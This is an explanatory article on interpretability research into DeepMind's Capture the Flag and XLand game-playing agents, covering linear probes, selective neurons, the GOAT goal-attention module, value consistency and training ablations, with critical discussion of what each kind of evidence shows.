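# Interpretability analyses of generally capable agents trained in open-ended task spaces

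## The agents, their worlds and the ways to inspect them

Between 2019 and 2023, DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, trained a series of software agents to play games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The first agents played Capture the Flag. Their successors played in XLand, a task space in which a program generates both the terrain and the scoring rules, so an agent can face games it has never played. Besides measuring performance, DeepMind's researchers did interpretability work, looking for evidence about what the agents represent internally and how they handle unfamiliar tasks.

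Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that their final agent, the 2021 XLand agent, collected at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve. High scores don't show how an agent chooses its actions, because different processes can earn the same score. Suppose the agent carries a purple sphere across the map, sets it beside a yellow one and earns reward. It may be following a goal, meaning that it tracks what the current task rewards and acts accordingly. It may be running a learned search, trying out arrangements of objects until one looks right. Or it may have fixed habits, such as picking up whatever is near, bringing objects together and staying close to the other player, that earn reward often enough in the tasks the generator produces. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Generally capable agents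 emerge from open-ended play* (2021), says that the agent's intentions are hard to pinpoint because many of its behaviours look accidental but recur consistently.

These accounts make different predictions once circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, for instance by competently avoiding obstacles on the way to the wrong place. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the idea formally. Let R be the reward the designers intended and R′ some other reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent behaves as a maximiser of R′ would in both the training environments and new ones, but a maximiser of R would behave the same way only in the training environments. Scores from the training environments, however many, therefore cannot show whether the agent is maximising R or R′.

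New test tasks help distinguish habit from reasoning only to the extent that they break the regularities of training. Stooke and colleagues kept their test games and worlds out of the training set, but they produced both sets by similar procedures. In training, every upper floor those procedures created had a way up. An agent that habitually looks for ramps could therefore score about as well across thousands of generated tasks as one that works out how to gain height.

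### Reward, memory and attention

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and may earn a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to collect more reward in the long run. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. Most such systems also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come.

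An XLand agent sees its world in first person, so a single image does not show what is behind it or around a corner. Recurrent memory helps by carrying a list of numbers from each step to the next and updating it with every new observation, so that past events can influence present actions. In *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024), an agent had to move to a target. When its recurrent connections were set to zero, its policy pointed towards the target only if the agent was already close to it. The numbers in such a memory are examples of activations, the quantities a network computes as it runs. Activations change at every step, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

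Attention lets a network read selectively from stored information. The network computes a query, compares it with a label attached to each stored item, and averages the items, giving the closest matches the most weight. The 2021 XLand agent combines attention with a recurrent memory, and its goal-attention (GOAT) module uses the current goal as the query. The 2023 Adaptive Agent (AdA) instead relies on a Transformer, which applies attention to a long stretch of the agent's past.

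### What an XLand task consists of

A task in XLand 1.0, the 2021 version, consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the co-players. The world is the initial state of the simulation, including a terrain of tiles at different heights, movable objects, and the players' starting positions. Stooke and colleagues estimate that even a nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10^16 usable layouts. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to where it began. Most games have two or three players, and each run, or episode, lasts 900 steps, equivalent to two minutes of play.

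Goals are combinations of predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the world. XLand 1.0 builds its predicates from four relations, and each has an exact test:

- *near* holds if two things are at most one metre apart, measured between their surfaces and not their centres (a player is 1.65 metres tall);
- *on* holds if a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour;
- *see*, for a player, holds if the thing in question would appear in that player's field of view;
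- *hold* holds if a player has the object in its carrying beam.

These relations yield 212 predicates when applied to the available players, objects and floors. A goal may also require that a predicate be false. An option is a set of predicates that must all hold at once, and a goal is a list of options, any one of which is enough.

Take the goal "hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". English leaves open whether the player or the purple sphere has to be near the yellow one, and the goal language forces a choice. Choosing the sphere gives three predicates:

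- H: hold(me, purple sphere)
- N: near(purple sphere, yellow sphere)
- S: see(me, opponent)

The first option is "H and N" and the second is "S" alone. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

r = max( min(H, N), S ).

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete.

| State of the world | H | N | S | Reward |
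|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the purple sphere; the yellow sphere is across the map and the opponent is out of view | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent holds the purple sphere beside the yellow one; the opponent is still out of view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent has dropped the purple sphere far from the yellow one; the opponent is in view | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Completing half of an option earns nothing, as the first state shows, and completing both options at once would still earn only 1. The agent receives this reward at every step, so its task is to reach a rewarding state early and stay there. The second and third states give the same reward for different reasons. In the third, the opponent may have wandered into view by chance. We therefore can't tell from a record of rewards which option the agent was pursuing, or whether it was pursuing one at all.

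The language has about 200 predicates. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three options of three predicates each allow more than 10^37 distinct two-player games. No agent could memorise them one by one, but the games share so many parts that habits can still carry over from one to another.

### What the 2021 agent receives, and what it does not

At each step, the 2021 XLand agent receives a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels. It also receives its previous action, its goal, its own acceleration, whether it is holding something, and the distance to the held object and the force on it. According to the technical paper, the goal is encoded as a grid of numbers that marks each predicate as required, negated or absent, with a second grid that identifies the predicates. DeepMind refers to a "text description" of the goal in its public summary, but the agent's ability to follow goals is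 not evidence that it understands English.

The agent does not see its co-players' goals and can only infer them from what the co-players do. The policy also receives no reward as input, past or present. During training, the last reward feeds into one of the value estimates, which helps to adjust the weights, but it never reaches the part of the network that selects actions. When the two spheres in the example come together, the policy therefore receives no separate signal of success. Any internal signal that separates rewarding states from unrewarding ones has to come from the image, the bodily signals, the goal and the agent's memory of them.

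### Success at first sight and improvement with practice

Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does on a task it has never attempted. Stooke and colleagues tested the 2021 agent this way on tasks absent from its training. The agent's memory still operates during a zero-shot run, and 900 steps give it plenty of time to try something, observe the result and try something else.

In-context adaptation is improvement on a new task through memory alone, while the weights stay fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the paper that introduced AdA, measures it by giving the agent several trials at the same task. The environment resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. The score with a single trial measures zero-shot ability, and the rise in the last trial's score as the agent gets more trials measures adaptation. An agent could have high zero-shot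 scores without adapting at all. DeepMind trained AdA in XLand 2.0, which adds rules, sometimes hidden, that change how objects behave, so the agent often has to use its first trials to experiment.

Such adaptation can arise from meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), in which training across many tasks teaches the network to use its memory as a learning procedure. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two closed boxes, one of which holds a reward. The reward's location stays the same for all six trials of a task but varies at random between tasks. An agent whose memory resets after every trial can only guess, and it collects three rewards on average. An agent that remembers the outcome of its first guess is right half the time on the first trial and every time on the next five, for an average of 5.5. Training to maximise the total over all six trials therefore pushes the weights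 towards values that make the network record the outcome and act on it. The network learns the rule "if the box was empty, switch" without a programmer writing it. It applies the rule by updating its memory, and this continues to work after the researchers have frozen the weights.

Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL^2*, described this arrangement as a fast learner inside a slow one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly sets the weights of a recurrent network, whose activations hold the state of a fast algorithm that learns the task at hand. Both their network and AdA receive rewards as input, unlike the 2021 XLand agent. According to *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights and can explore in its own way. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists black-box methods, the family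 AdA belongs to, as one of three main types. The term "black-box" fits AdA because knowing exactly how DeepMind trained it does not reveal what procedure its memory carries out.

The procedure may also be less general than it seems. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a hypothesis that early meta-trained agents identify which training task a new task most resembles, then act as if they were in that training task. In the two-box example, this barely differs from learning a procedure, since there are only two tasks to recognise. The difference matters when a new task resembles nothing in training, because recognition would then help little, while a general learning procedure could still make progress. Moeini and colleagues count AdA among the later systems that generalise further, but they regard the reason for the improvement as an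 open problem.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have four main ways to inspect an agent beyond measuring its score, and the goal about the two spheres and the opponent can illustrate all of them.

A probe is a decoder fitted to an agent's activations. To look for the predicate "the purple sphere is near the yellow sphere", a researcher would record activations over many episodes, label each moment true or false, and check whether a simple rule can predict the labels from activations at moments not used to fit it. In the most common form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the rule multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the agent uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) relays the warning that a more complex decoder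 may pick out features the network does not rely on. Stooke and colleagues applied a form of decoding to the 2021 agent.

In a training ablation, researchers retrain the agent without one component and compare performance to see whether that component contributes. For AdA, DeepMind trained versions with different kinds of memory and found that a plain recurrent network, without attention, did not adapt in XLand 2.0. Because an ablation compares separately trained networks, it can show that attention helps but not what attention computes in the finished agent. The main text of the AdA paper relies on ablations and observed behaviour, not decoded activations.

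A hand-authored task is one that researchers design to test a single behaviour, by putting the agent in a situation where competing explanations predict different actions. DeepMind also calls these "probe tasks", although they involve no decoder. For example, a designer could start the agent with the opponent in full view and two spheres nearby. An agent following its goal would keep looking at the opponent, because the goal's second option already gives reward, whereas a habit of collecting spheres would make it look away. Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 hand-authored tasks, and the AdA team wrote 58, including 30 for a single player.

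In an activation intervention, researchers change a trained agent's internal activations while it runs and observe what it then does. This can show whether a particular internal state affects behaviour. If a probe had found a pattern in the activations that stands for "opponent in view", a researcher could impose that pattern while the opponent was hidden and see whether the agent stopped as if it were being rewarded for seeing the opponent. The researcher would also need to compare the result with the effects of other changes of similar size, because a large enough disturbance will alter any network's behaviour. In the 2021 paper's "goal interventions", the researchers replaced the goal supplied to the agent partway through an episode. This changes an input, so those experiments belong with the hand-authored tasks.

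## What was decoded from the Capture the Flag agents (2019)

DeepMind's researchers decoded facts about a game from an agent's activations before they built XLand. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena, and named their strongest design the For The Win (FTW) agent. The 2018 preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describes how they looked for knowledge of the game inside the agent.

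Two teams play for five minutes. A player scores by touching the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home, but the capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base, and any flag they were carrying drops and becomes "stray". A program generated a new maze for every indoor game. The outdoor maps came from a set of 1,000, ten of which the researchers kept for evaluation. The agents therefore could not rely on memorising one layout.

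The FTW agent received an 84 by 84 pixel image 15 times a second, along with its previous action and, unlike the policy of the 2021 XLand agent, its previous reward. For memory, it had two recurrent networks, a fast one that updated at every step and a slow one that updated every 5 to 20 steps (about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds). The slow network predicted how part of the agent's internal state would develop until its own next update, and training penalised the fast network for straying from that prediction. A separate memory store let the agent look up earlier moments of the game. Thirty agents trained together, each playing about 450,000 two-against-two games. Their rewards depended on 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or being tagged, and training adjusted the weight on each event to favour winning.

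### How the researchers tested for knowledge

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 features. The game engine supplied the true answers.

The count of 200 overstates the test's breadth. At the agent's frame rate, 20 frames last at most 1.3 seconds, and a teammate who is carrying a flag now was usually carrying it a second ago. A correct answer about the near future also doesn't require planning. If the agent is a few steps from the opponent's base and moving towards it, its position and direction indicate where it will be a second later.

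For each feature, the researchers fitted a probe to the activations of both recurrent networks. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Their data covered 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 full games. They balanced the regression so that the more common answer would not dominate the fit, and they tested each probe on episodes not used to fit it. Consecutive moments in a game look almost identical, so using moments from the same game for both fitting and testing would have inflated the probes' scores.

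The researchers scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when a feature is true than to a randomly chosen moment when it is false. The AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

In the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues say the agent has "knowledge" of a feature if a probe recovers it with "sufficient accuracy", but they set no numerical threshold and do not count how many of the 200 features met this standard. They calculate the percentage of linearly decodable game knowledge in their chart by averaging scaled AUC scores over all the features, so a value of 80% would not mean that 160 features were recovered with sufficient accuracy.

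The paper's text gives a score for only one feature, "both flags are stray". The probe reached an AUC of 91% on the FTW agent, against 70% on a baseline agent trained by playing against copies of itself. An AUC of 91% is a good score, but most of the probe's reports of stray flags could still be wrong if such moments are rare. Suppose both flags are stray in one moment out of 100, and the probe catches 83% of those moments while raising a false alarm in 17% of the others, which is about what an AUC of 91% allows. Out of 10,000 moments, it would find 83 of the 100 real cases and raise nearly 1,700 false alarms, so fewer than one in 20 of its reports would be correct. The activations would carry information about the flags, but far too little to tell whether both were stray at any given moment.

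The 21-point gap is also hard to attribute to any one part of the FTW agent, because the baseline differed in several ways. It had a single recurrent network, hand-set rewards and no population of other agents to play against. The researchers also probed an untrained FTW network with random weights in the same way, which is a more useful control for the decoding. Random weights preserve some information from an image, so a linear probe may recover some facts from an untrained network, and only the improvement over that network can count as something the agent learned.

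### How the results changed over training

The researchers repeated the decoding at several stages of training. Information about the agent's own base became decodable first, then information about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of concepts through reinforcement learning alone, since nobody trained the agent to answer the 40 questions.

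Some of the information decoded from the agent's network was already available in its inputs. Each player's screen displays flag status, and because a teammate or opponent picking up a flag is among the events that determine reward, information about these pickups could also reach the network through its reward input. One of the agents' two auxiliary training tasks, predicting upcoming rewards from short sequences of observations, further encouraged the network to encode flag events. For features of this kind, successful decoding may show only that the network preserved a signal it had received. The result for two stray flags is more interesting if the agent had to combine events it saw at different times, but an AUC score does not show whether it did.

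### Single neurons, response maps and clusters

Because logistic regression can draw on every neuron at once, the researchers also tested whether any single neuron encoded a fact by itself. They recorded 100 games against scripted opponents of medium skill. For each game fact, they searched for the single neuron and cut-off value that best separated moments when the fact was true from moments when it was false. They called the neuron distinctly selective if this rule was right in more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps.

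The FTW agent had four highly selective neurons and the self-play baseline had two. One of the four responded when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's summary for general readers, also describes a neuron that became active when the opponents had taken the agent's own flag. This information was spread over many neurons after about 45,000 games, and a single neuron came to represent it only at around 200,000 games.

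According to the preprint, the teammate neuron was active "if and only if" the teammate held the flag, but the 97% criterion can't support a claim that strong. A 3% error rate amounts to 135 steps, or nine seconds, in every five-minute game. The criterion is also easy to meet for rare events, because always predicting "no" is 98% accurate for something that happens 2% of the time. Flag possession is probably too common for this second problem to apply, given how often these agents captured flags.

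The neural response map shows how all the neurons respond to one fact. For a feature y and activations h, the researchers calculated

response = (average of h when y is true) − (average of h when y is false).

This gives one number per neuron. If a neuron averages 0.8 while the teammate holds the flag and 0.1 at other times, its response is 0.7. The researchers then arranged the neurons on a plane, with similarly active ones close together, and coloured each neuron by its response. Comparing the maps for two features shows which groups of neurons are more active in one situation than in another. But a neuron's averages can differ even when its activity in the two situations overlaps heavily, and the difference can arise indirectly. If the agent usually runs home when its teammate has the flag, neurons that respond to the way home will show a high response on the map for "teammate has the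 flag". Stooke and colleagues later cited the neural response map as an earlier way to visualise an agent's current state. For the 2021 XLand agent, they used Kohonen maps, which group similar activations without using labels.

The researchers also plotted whole activation patterns, one point for each moment of play, using t-SNE, which places similar patterns near one another on a plane. They coloured the points by flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game after a tag. Points of the same colour formed clusters. The self-play baseline's clusters were less coherent, especially for flag possession.

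Wall colour could explain part of this pattern. In the indoor mazes, the red team's base had red walls, the blue team's had blue, empty rooms were grey and corridors were yellow. A network that did little more than register the dominant colour on the screen would therefore also produce clusters by room type. The clusters for flag possession are better evidence of learned organisation, although the on-screen display could also have contributed to them.

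### Comparisons with human players

The researchers had no activations to decode for human players, so they compared people and agents by their behaviour. They cut games into two-second segments, described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, and used an unsupervised method to sort the segments into 32 kinds of behaviour. Some of these match tactics familiar from human play, such as defending the home base, following a teammate, or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear.

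Counting how often each behaviour occurred gave a profile for every type of player. The human profile was closest to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 games, less than halfway through its training. According to a chart in DeepMind's summary, the agent overtook strong human players at about 180,000 games. It kept improving while its behaviour grew less like theirs. For example, following a teammate became common midway through training and had mostly disappeared by the end.

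In a tournament with 40 human players, pairs of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. In a further test, two professional games testers practised for six hours on one fixed, complex map, charted the routes the agents preferred and learned to win consistently by avoiding them. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents evidently had stable habits that opponents could exploit, given time to study them. The decoding results had not revealed this weakness, because the 40 questions were about the state of the game, not how the agent chose its routes.

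### What the researchers tested causally

The clearest causal evidence comes from a training ablation in which Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the agent's two-speed memory with a single ordinary recurrent network. They tested the agents on a version of Capture the Flag without opponents, in which two teammates fetch flags from an unfamiliar maze. The full agent averaged 37 flags per match, the ablated one 23, and scripted bots 14. The two-speed design therefore helped the agents navigate and coordinate, but the comparison does not show which information in the memory made the difference.

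Records of the agent's memory lookups suggest that it may have used stored memories to choose its route. On 1,000 generated maps, the trained agent disproportionately retrieved memories stored near its own base and just outside the opponent's base. In one game it recalled its own recent path while exploring, and later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opponent's base. Lookups feed directly into the network's computation, so these results are closer to evidence of use than a successful probe is. To confirm that the memories affected the route, the researchers would have had to block or swap them and check whether the route changed.

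The researchers also discarded some of the trained agent's attempts to tag opponents, which cut its tagging accuracy from 80% to 40%, slightly below the human figure of 48%. Its probability of beating a scripted team fell from 100% to 90%, so accurate tagging accounted for only part of its success.

For the selective neurons, the researchers measured how strongly each one would react to a small change in each pixel. One neuron, for "an opponent is holding a flag", was first sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. After the agent's team tagged the carrier and returned the flag, the neuron became sensitive to the on-screen display. This analysis shows what influences a neuron but not what effect the neuron has, and the preprint reports no experiment in which the researchers switched a neuron off or forced it on.

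A neuron can track a fact closely without affecting behaviour much. Researchers can test whether a network relies on its selective units by removing them, as Hayne, Suresh and colleagues point out in *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022). Ari Morcos, a member of the Capture the Flag team, had already co-written a study of this kind on image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). In networks trained on a standard set of small images, more selective units tended to be less important to the output, with a correlation of −0.43. Most of that effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units from a larger trained classifier did less damage than removing units at random.

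The evidence is mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. It also notes that switching off a unit after training tests a network that was trained with that unit present. All these results come from networks that classify inputs, and an agent with a memory might use its selective neurons differently. The results still rule out treating a neuron's accuracy as a measure of its importance. Forcing the teammate neuron on while the teammate had no flag could have tested whether that neuron mattered.

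Even that experiment would have left one ambiguity, because every game of Capture the Flag has the same rules and goal. The FTW agent therefore received no description of its goal and needed none. Whenever its teammate picked up the flag, the most useful thing for the agent to do changed in the same way. A neuron that responds at that moment could represent the fact that the teammate has the flag or the task that follows from it, such as clearing the way home. To tell these apart, researchers would need games in which the same fact requires different actions, depending on a goal they can change.

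## How the 2021 XLand agent was built to track its goal

In XLand, each agent receives its goal as a separate input, and Stooke and colleagues built the 2021 agent's network around that separation. One part of the network summarises what the agent has perceived, without access to the goal. A later part, the GOAT module, uses the goal to select from this summary. The network also predicts whether each predicate in the goal is true and estimates how much reward each option would bring. Researchers can read both sets of numbers directly.

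### One time step through the network

At each step, an image-processing network condenses the agent's view into 256 numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, takes in these numbers and the agent's bodily signals, such as the force on a held object, and produces an output, m.

The LSTM never receives the goal as input, so if two copies of the agent had different goals but exactly the same sensory input, m would be identical in both. In practice, m still carries information about the goal, because the goal affects where the agent goes and therefore what it sees. An agent that has to hold the purple sphere walks up to it, whereas an agent that has to watch its opponent may never look at the sphere. A probe might therefore recover the goal from m.

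Next, a small network called the predicate predictor estimates which of the goal's predicates are true. It takes m and an encoding of one predicate, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow sphere", and outputs a probability. It evaluates only the predicates in the current goal, not all 212. During training, the simulator supplied the correct answers, and the training procedure penalised wrong predictions. Stooke and colleagues describe this penalty as shaping the network's internal representations without explicitly affecting the policy, but the predictions do reach the policy because the GOAT module uses them as an input.

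Another network converts the goal into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. It encodes each predicate by its relation and the colour and shape of the two things involved. It then adds the encodings within each option, processes the sums, and adds the results across options. Order doesn't affect the sums, so "A or B" and "B or A" have the same embedding.

The GOAT module then reads from m by attention, using a query that combines the goal embedding with the predicate predictions. It expands m to 1,024 numbers and arranges them as 32 items of 32 numbers each. These items are slices of the agent's present summary, whereas the items in the Capture the Flag agent's memory lookups were separate moments from its past. The design doesn't assign items to particular objects or predicates, so a high attention weight on one item would not by itself show which part of the scene mattered.

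The result is a hidden state, h₀, for the full goal. The module repeats the computation for each option as if it were the whole goal, so a goal with two options gives two more hidden states, h₁ and h₂. Another small network converts each hidden state into a value estimate, giving v₀, v₁ and v₂. The designers intended v₁ to estimate the future reward the agent would collect if it pursued only option 1. Training discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away, or about 13 seconds, counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. So an option the agent can complete quickly is worth more than an equally certain one that takes longer.

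Finally, the module combines the hidden states into one, giving more weight to those with higher values, and the policy selects an action from the combined state. In its public summary, DeepMind calls the values "estimates of subgoals". The word "subgoals" could mislead, because an option is an alternative way to earn the full reward, not a step towards it.

The designers put the GOAT module after the memory because comparing options inside the memory would have meant running a separate copy of the memory for each option throughout the episode. With the goal kept out of the memory, the agent can use a single summary for every option. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this arrangement also makes it easier for the agent to cope when its goal changes partway through an episode. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA reuses the design of the 2021 goal embedder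 but feeds the encoded observation, including the goal, into its Transformer memory.

The GOAT module has no memory of its own, so it does not carry its weighting of the options over to the next step, and it has no stored plan to revise when the agent changes option. If the agent sticks with an option for a while, it does so because each new comparison comes out the same way, perhaps helped by traces in m of what the agent has been doing.

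### Value consistency

The comparison between options rests on a theorem about optimal play. Let g be a goal with options g₁ to gₖ, and let V*(g) be the expected total reward of the best possible policy for g, with the world and the other players held fixed. Then

V*(g) ≥ max( V*(g₁), …, V*(gₖ) ).

A goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option alone. Suppose an agent with goal g follows π₁, the best policy for option 1. At every step, the reward for g is the maximum over all the options, so it is never lower than the reward for option 1. The agent therefore collects at least V*(g₁), and the best policy for g must do at least as well.

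The full goal can also be worth more than any single option. For the earlier goal, "hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent", suppose the opponent will be in view for the next ten seconds and the agent needs those ten seconds to bring the spheres together. Under the full goal, the agent can earn reward for seeing the opponent while it works, and then for holding the spheres near each other. Either option alone would give reward for only part of that time.

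Stooke and colleagues call this property value consistency. Their theorem also gives an upper bound, but they state it backwards. They say that adding predicates to an option can only raise the value of a goal, but each predicate is a further condition, so adding one can only lower the reward. For example, "hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere" is true in fewer states than "hold the purple sphere". Removing predicates gives a valid upper bound. The GOAT module relies only on the lower bound, so the mistake does not affect its design.

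An imperfect policy can violate the inequality. For example, an agent might hesitate between two options and collect less reward than it would with only one of them as its goal. The GOAT module uses the fact that such an agent would do better, if its value estimates are right, by acting as if the more valuable option were its entire goal.

### A worked example with two options

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the agent is holding the purple sphere, the yellow sphere is in sight a short walk away, and the opponent is hidden. The predicate predictor outputs 0.97 for "I hold the purple sphere", 0.04 for "the spheres are near each other" and 0.02 for "I see the opponent". The value estimates are 5.0 for the full goal, 5.3 for option 1 (the spheres) and 4.6 for option 2 (the opponent). Option 1 has a higher value than the full goal, which could not happen if the agent played optimally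 and estimated its values correctly.

In the main text of their paper, Stooke and colleagues say that the module switches to an option's hidden state if and only if that option's value is higher than the full goal's. The settings in their appendix describe something softer. The weight on each hidden state is

wᵢ = exp(vᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / 0.1),

where the sum runs over the full goal and all its options. The constant 0.1, called the temperature, controls how sharply the weights favour the highest value. The following table applies the formula to the example and to two variations on it.

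| v₀ (full goal) | v₁ (spheres) | v₂ (opponent) | Weight on h₀ | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
| 5.0 | 5.05 | 4.6 | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |

The module relies almost entirely on option 1's hidden state when that option's value leads by 0.3, but the policy acts on a blend of hidden states when the lead is only 0.05. Option 1 still contributes more than a quarter of the combined state when the full goal has the highest value. "Switching" is therefore a fair description only when the values are far enough apart.

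Two training penalties, or losses, make such switches less necessary over time. Let h be the combined hidden state and v the value computed from it. The losses are

(v − v₀)² and ‖h − h₀‖²,

where the second is the squared distance between two hidden states. Training treats v and h as fixed targets and moves v₀ and h₀ towards them. In the first row of the table, v would be about 5.29 if it were simply the weighted average of the three values. The value loss would then be about 0.08, and training would raise v₀ from 5.0 towards 5.29. The other loss would pull h₀ towards a state that comes almost entirely from option 1, so that in similar situations the agent would act more as if the spheres were its whole goal. Stooke and colleagues regard this as a step of policy improvement. Their argument assumes that the value estimates are roughly correct and that similar hidden states lead to similar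 actions.

A further loss ties v to the value estimate used by the reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the rewards the agent earns. None of these losses directly compares v₁ with what the agent would earn by pursuing option 1 alone. v₁ may still be accurate, because the module uses the same weights for every goal and some training games have only one option. What the network learns about "hold the purple sphere near the yellow sphere" as a complete goal can carry over to games where it is one of two options.

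### How consistent the trained agent was

Stooke and colleagues found that, after training, v₀ was at least as high as every option's value about 90% of the time on average, for goals with two or three options. If the estimates were unrelated, v₀ would be highest only a third of the time with two options and a quarter of the time with three. Those rates are a weak baseline, though, because the same weights compute all the estimates and the losses push them towards consistency. The researchers did not report the figure for an agent trained without those losses, so it is unclear how much the losses contributed.

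An agent can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, an agent that greatly overestimated the value of every full goal would always be consistent. A direct test of accuracy would place the agent in the same situation many times with option 1 as its only goal and compare the average reward it earns with v₁. The paper does not report such a test.

The 90% figure also indicates how the trained agent chose between options. When v₀ is highest, the full goal's hidden state, h₀, receives the largest weight, so in about nine frames out of ten h₀ contributed at least as much to the agent's actions as any option's state did. The network had learned to build the result of the comparison into h₀, so much of the choosing probably took place during the computation of h₀, where it can't be read from any single number.

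### The agent that changed course

Stooke and colleagues illustrate the option values with one episode. The goal had three options, each with a single predicate, including putting the black pyramid near the yellow sphere and putting it on the orange floor. At the start, the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the yellow sphere was behind it. The value of the full goal was closest to that of the orange-floor option, and the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor. After about 2.5 seconds, the yellow sphere came into view. The value of the sphere option rose steeply, and the value of the full goal now followed it. The agent took the pyramid to the sphere, then kept both objects close together and in view.

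The researchers say this case is an example of the module's internal reasoning and hints at "intentional decisions" about which option to satisfy. The order of events fits that interpretation, since the sphere option's value rose when the sphere appeared and the agent then changed direction. The value estimates also feed into the hidden state from which the policy selects actions, so they are more able to influence behaviour than a probe attached from outside.

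The episode does not show that the rise in the sphere option's value caused the agent to change course. According to Stooke and colleagues, the full goal's value stayed above the options' values even as those fluctuated, so the switching rule in their main text would not have applied. With the softer weighting, the sphere option's hidden state may have contributed to the blend, but the full goal's state would have had the largest weight. Seeing the sphere could have changed h₀ and the option's value separately, and the change in h₀ could have been the main reason the agent changed course.

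A simpler possible explanation is that the agent habitually carries whatever it holds to the nearest other object. Researchers could test this by repeating the episode without the sphere option in the goal. The agent should then continue to the orange floor if it compares options, but still go to the sphere if it is following the habit. To test the role of the values, they could hold the sphere option's value at its earlier level when the sphere appears and see whether the agent still turns. Without either test, the single episode illustrates how the module is supposed to work but is only weak evidence that it worked that way.

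### What the training ablations show

The researchers also tested whether performance improved with the GOAT module and with two parts of the training process, population-based training and dynamic task generation. In population-based training, several agents train in parallel, and copies of the better ones, with slightly altered settings, replace the worse ones. Dynamic task generation selects training tasks to suit the agent's current ability. It runs the agent and a policy that acts at random ten times each on every proposed task. With suitable settings, it keeps tasks on which the agent beats the random policy but does not yet score highly.

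For the main ablations, Stooke and colleagues used a setup similar to the one that produced the third of their five generations of agents. They trained each version for 20 billion steps and compared 10th-percentile scores. They divided the agent's score on each test game by an estimate of the best achievable score, then took the level that the agent reached or exceeded on 90% of the games. The final agent's 10th-percentile score was 82%.

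Training eight agents separately and comparing them, instead of using population-based training, lowered the best agent's performance by about 20%. Replacing the GOAT module with a simpler network as well lowered it by about another 30%. The combined reduction is about 44% if that 30% is relative to the already reduced score, or about 50% if it is relative to the original. Removing dynamic task generation alone lowered performance by about 65%.

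These percentages are not shares of the agent's success, because they add up to 115% and the components depend on one another. For example, population-based training also adjusts the thresholds that dynamic task generation uses to accept tasks, so removing either one changes how the other works.

DeepMind says in its summary that the goal-attentive agent (GOAT) learns more generally capable policies. The ablation supports this for the module as a whole, at least without population-based training, since the researchers did not report removing GOAT alone. It does not show which part of the module helped. The replacement network lacked the attention over the memory, the separate values for each option and the consistency losses. Any of these differences could explain the drop, as could keeping the goal out of the LSTM.

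The largest drop came from removing dynamic task generation, which selects tasks during training and has no role when the finished agent plays. A drop in performance is therefore poor evidence that the finished agent uses the removed component. GOAT's option comparison may likewise have helped mainly by training h₀ to contain good choices, and the finished agent might play almost as well without it. Researchers could check by forcing the trained network to use h₀ at every step and measuring the change in score.

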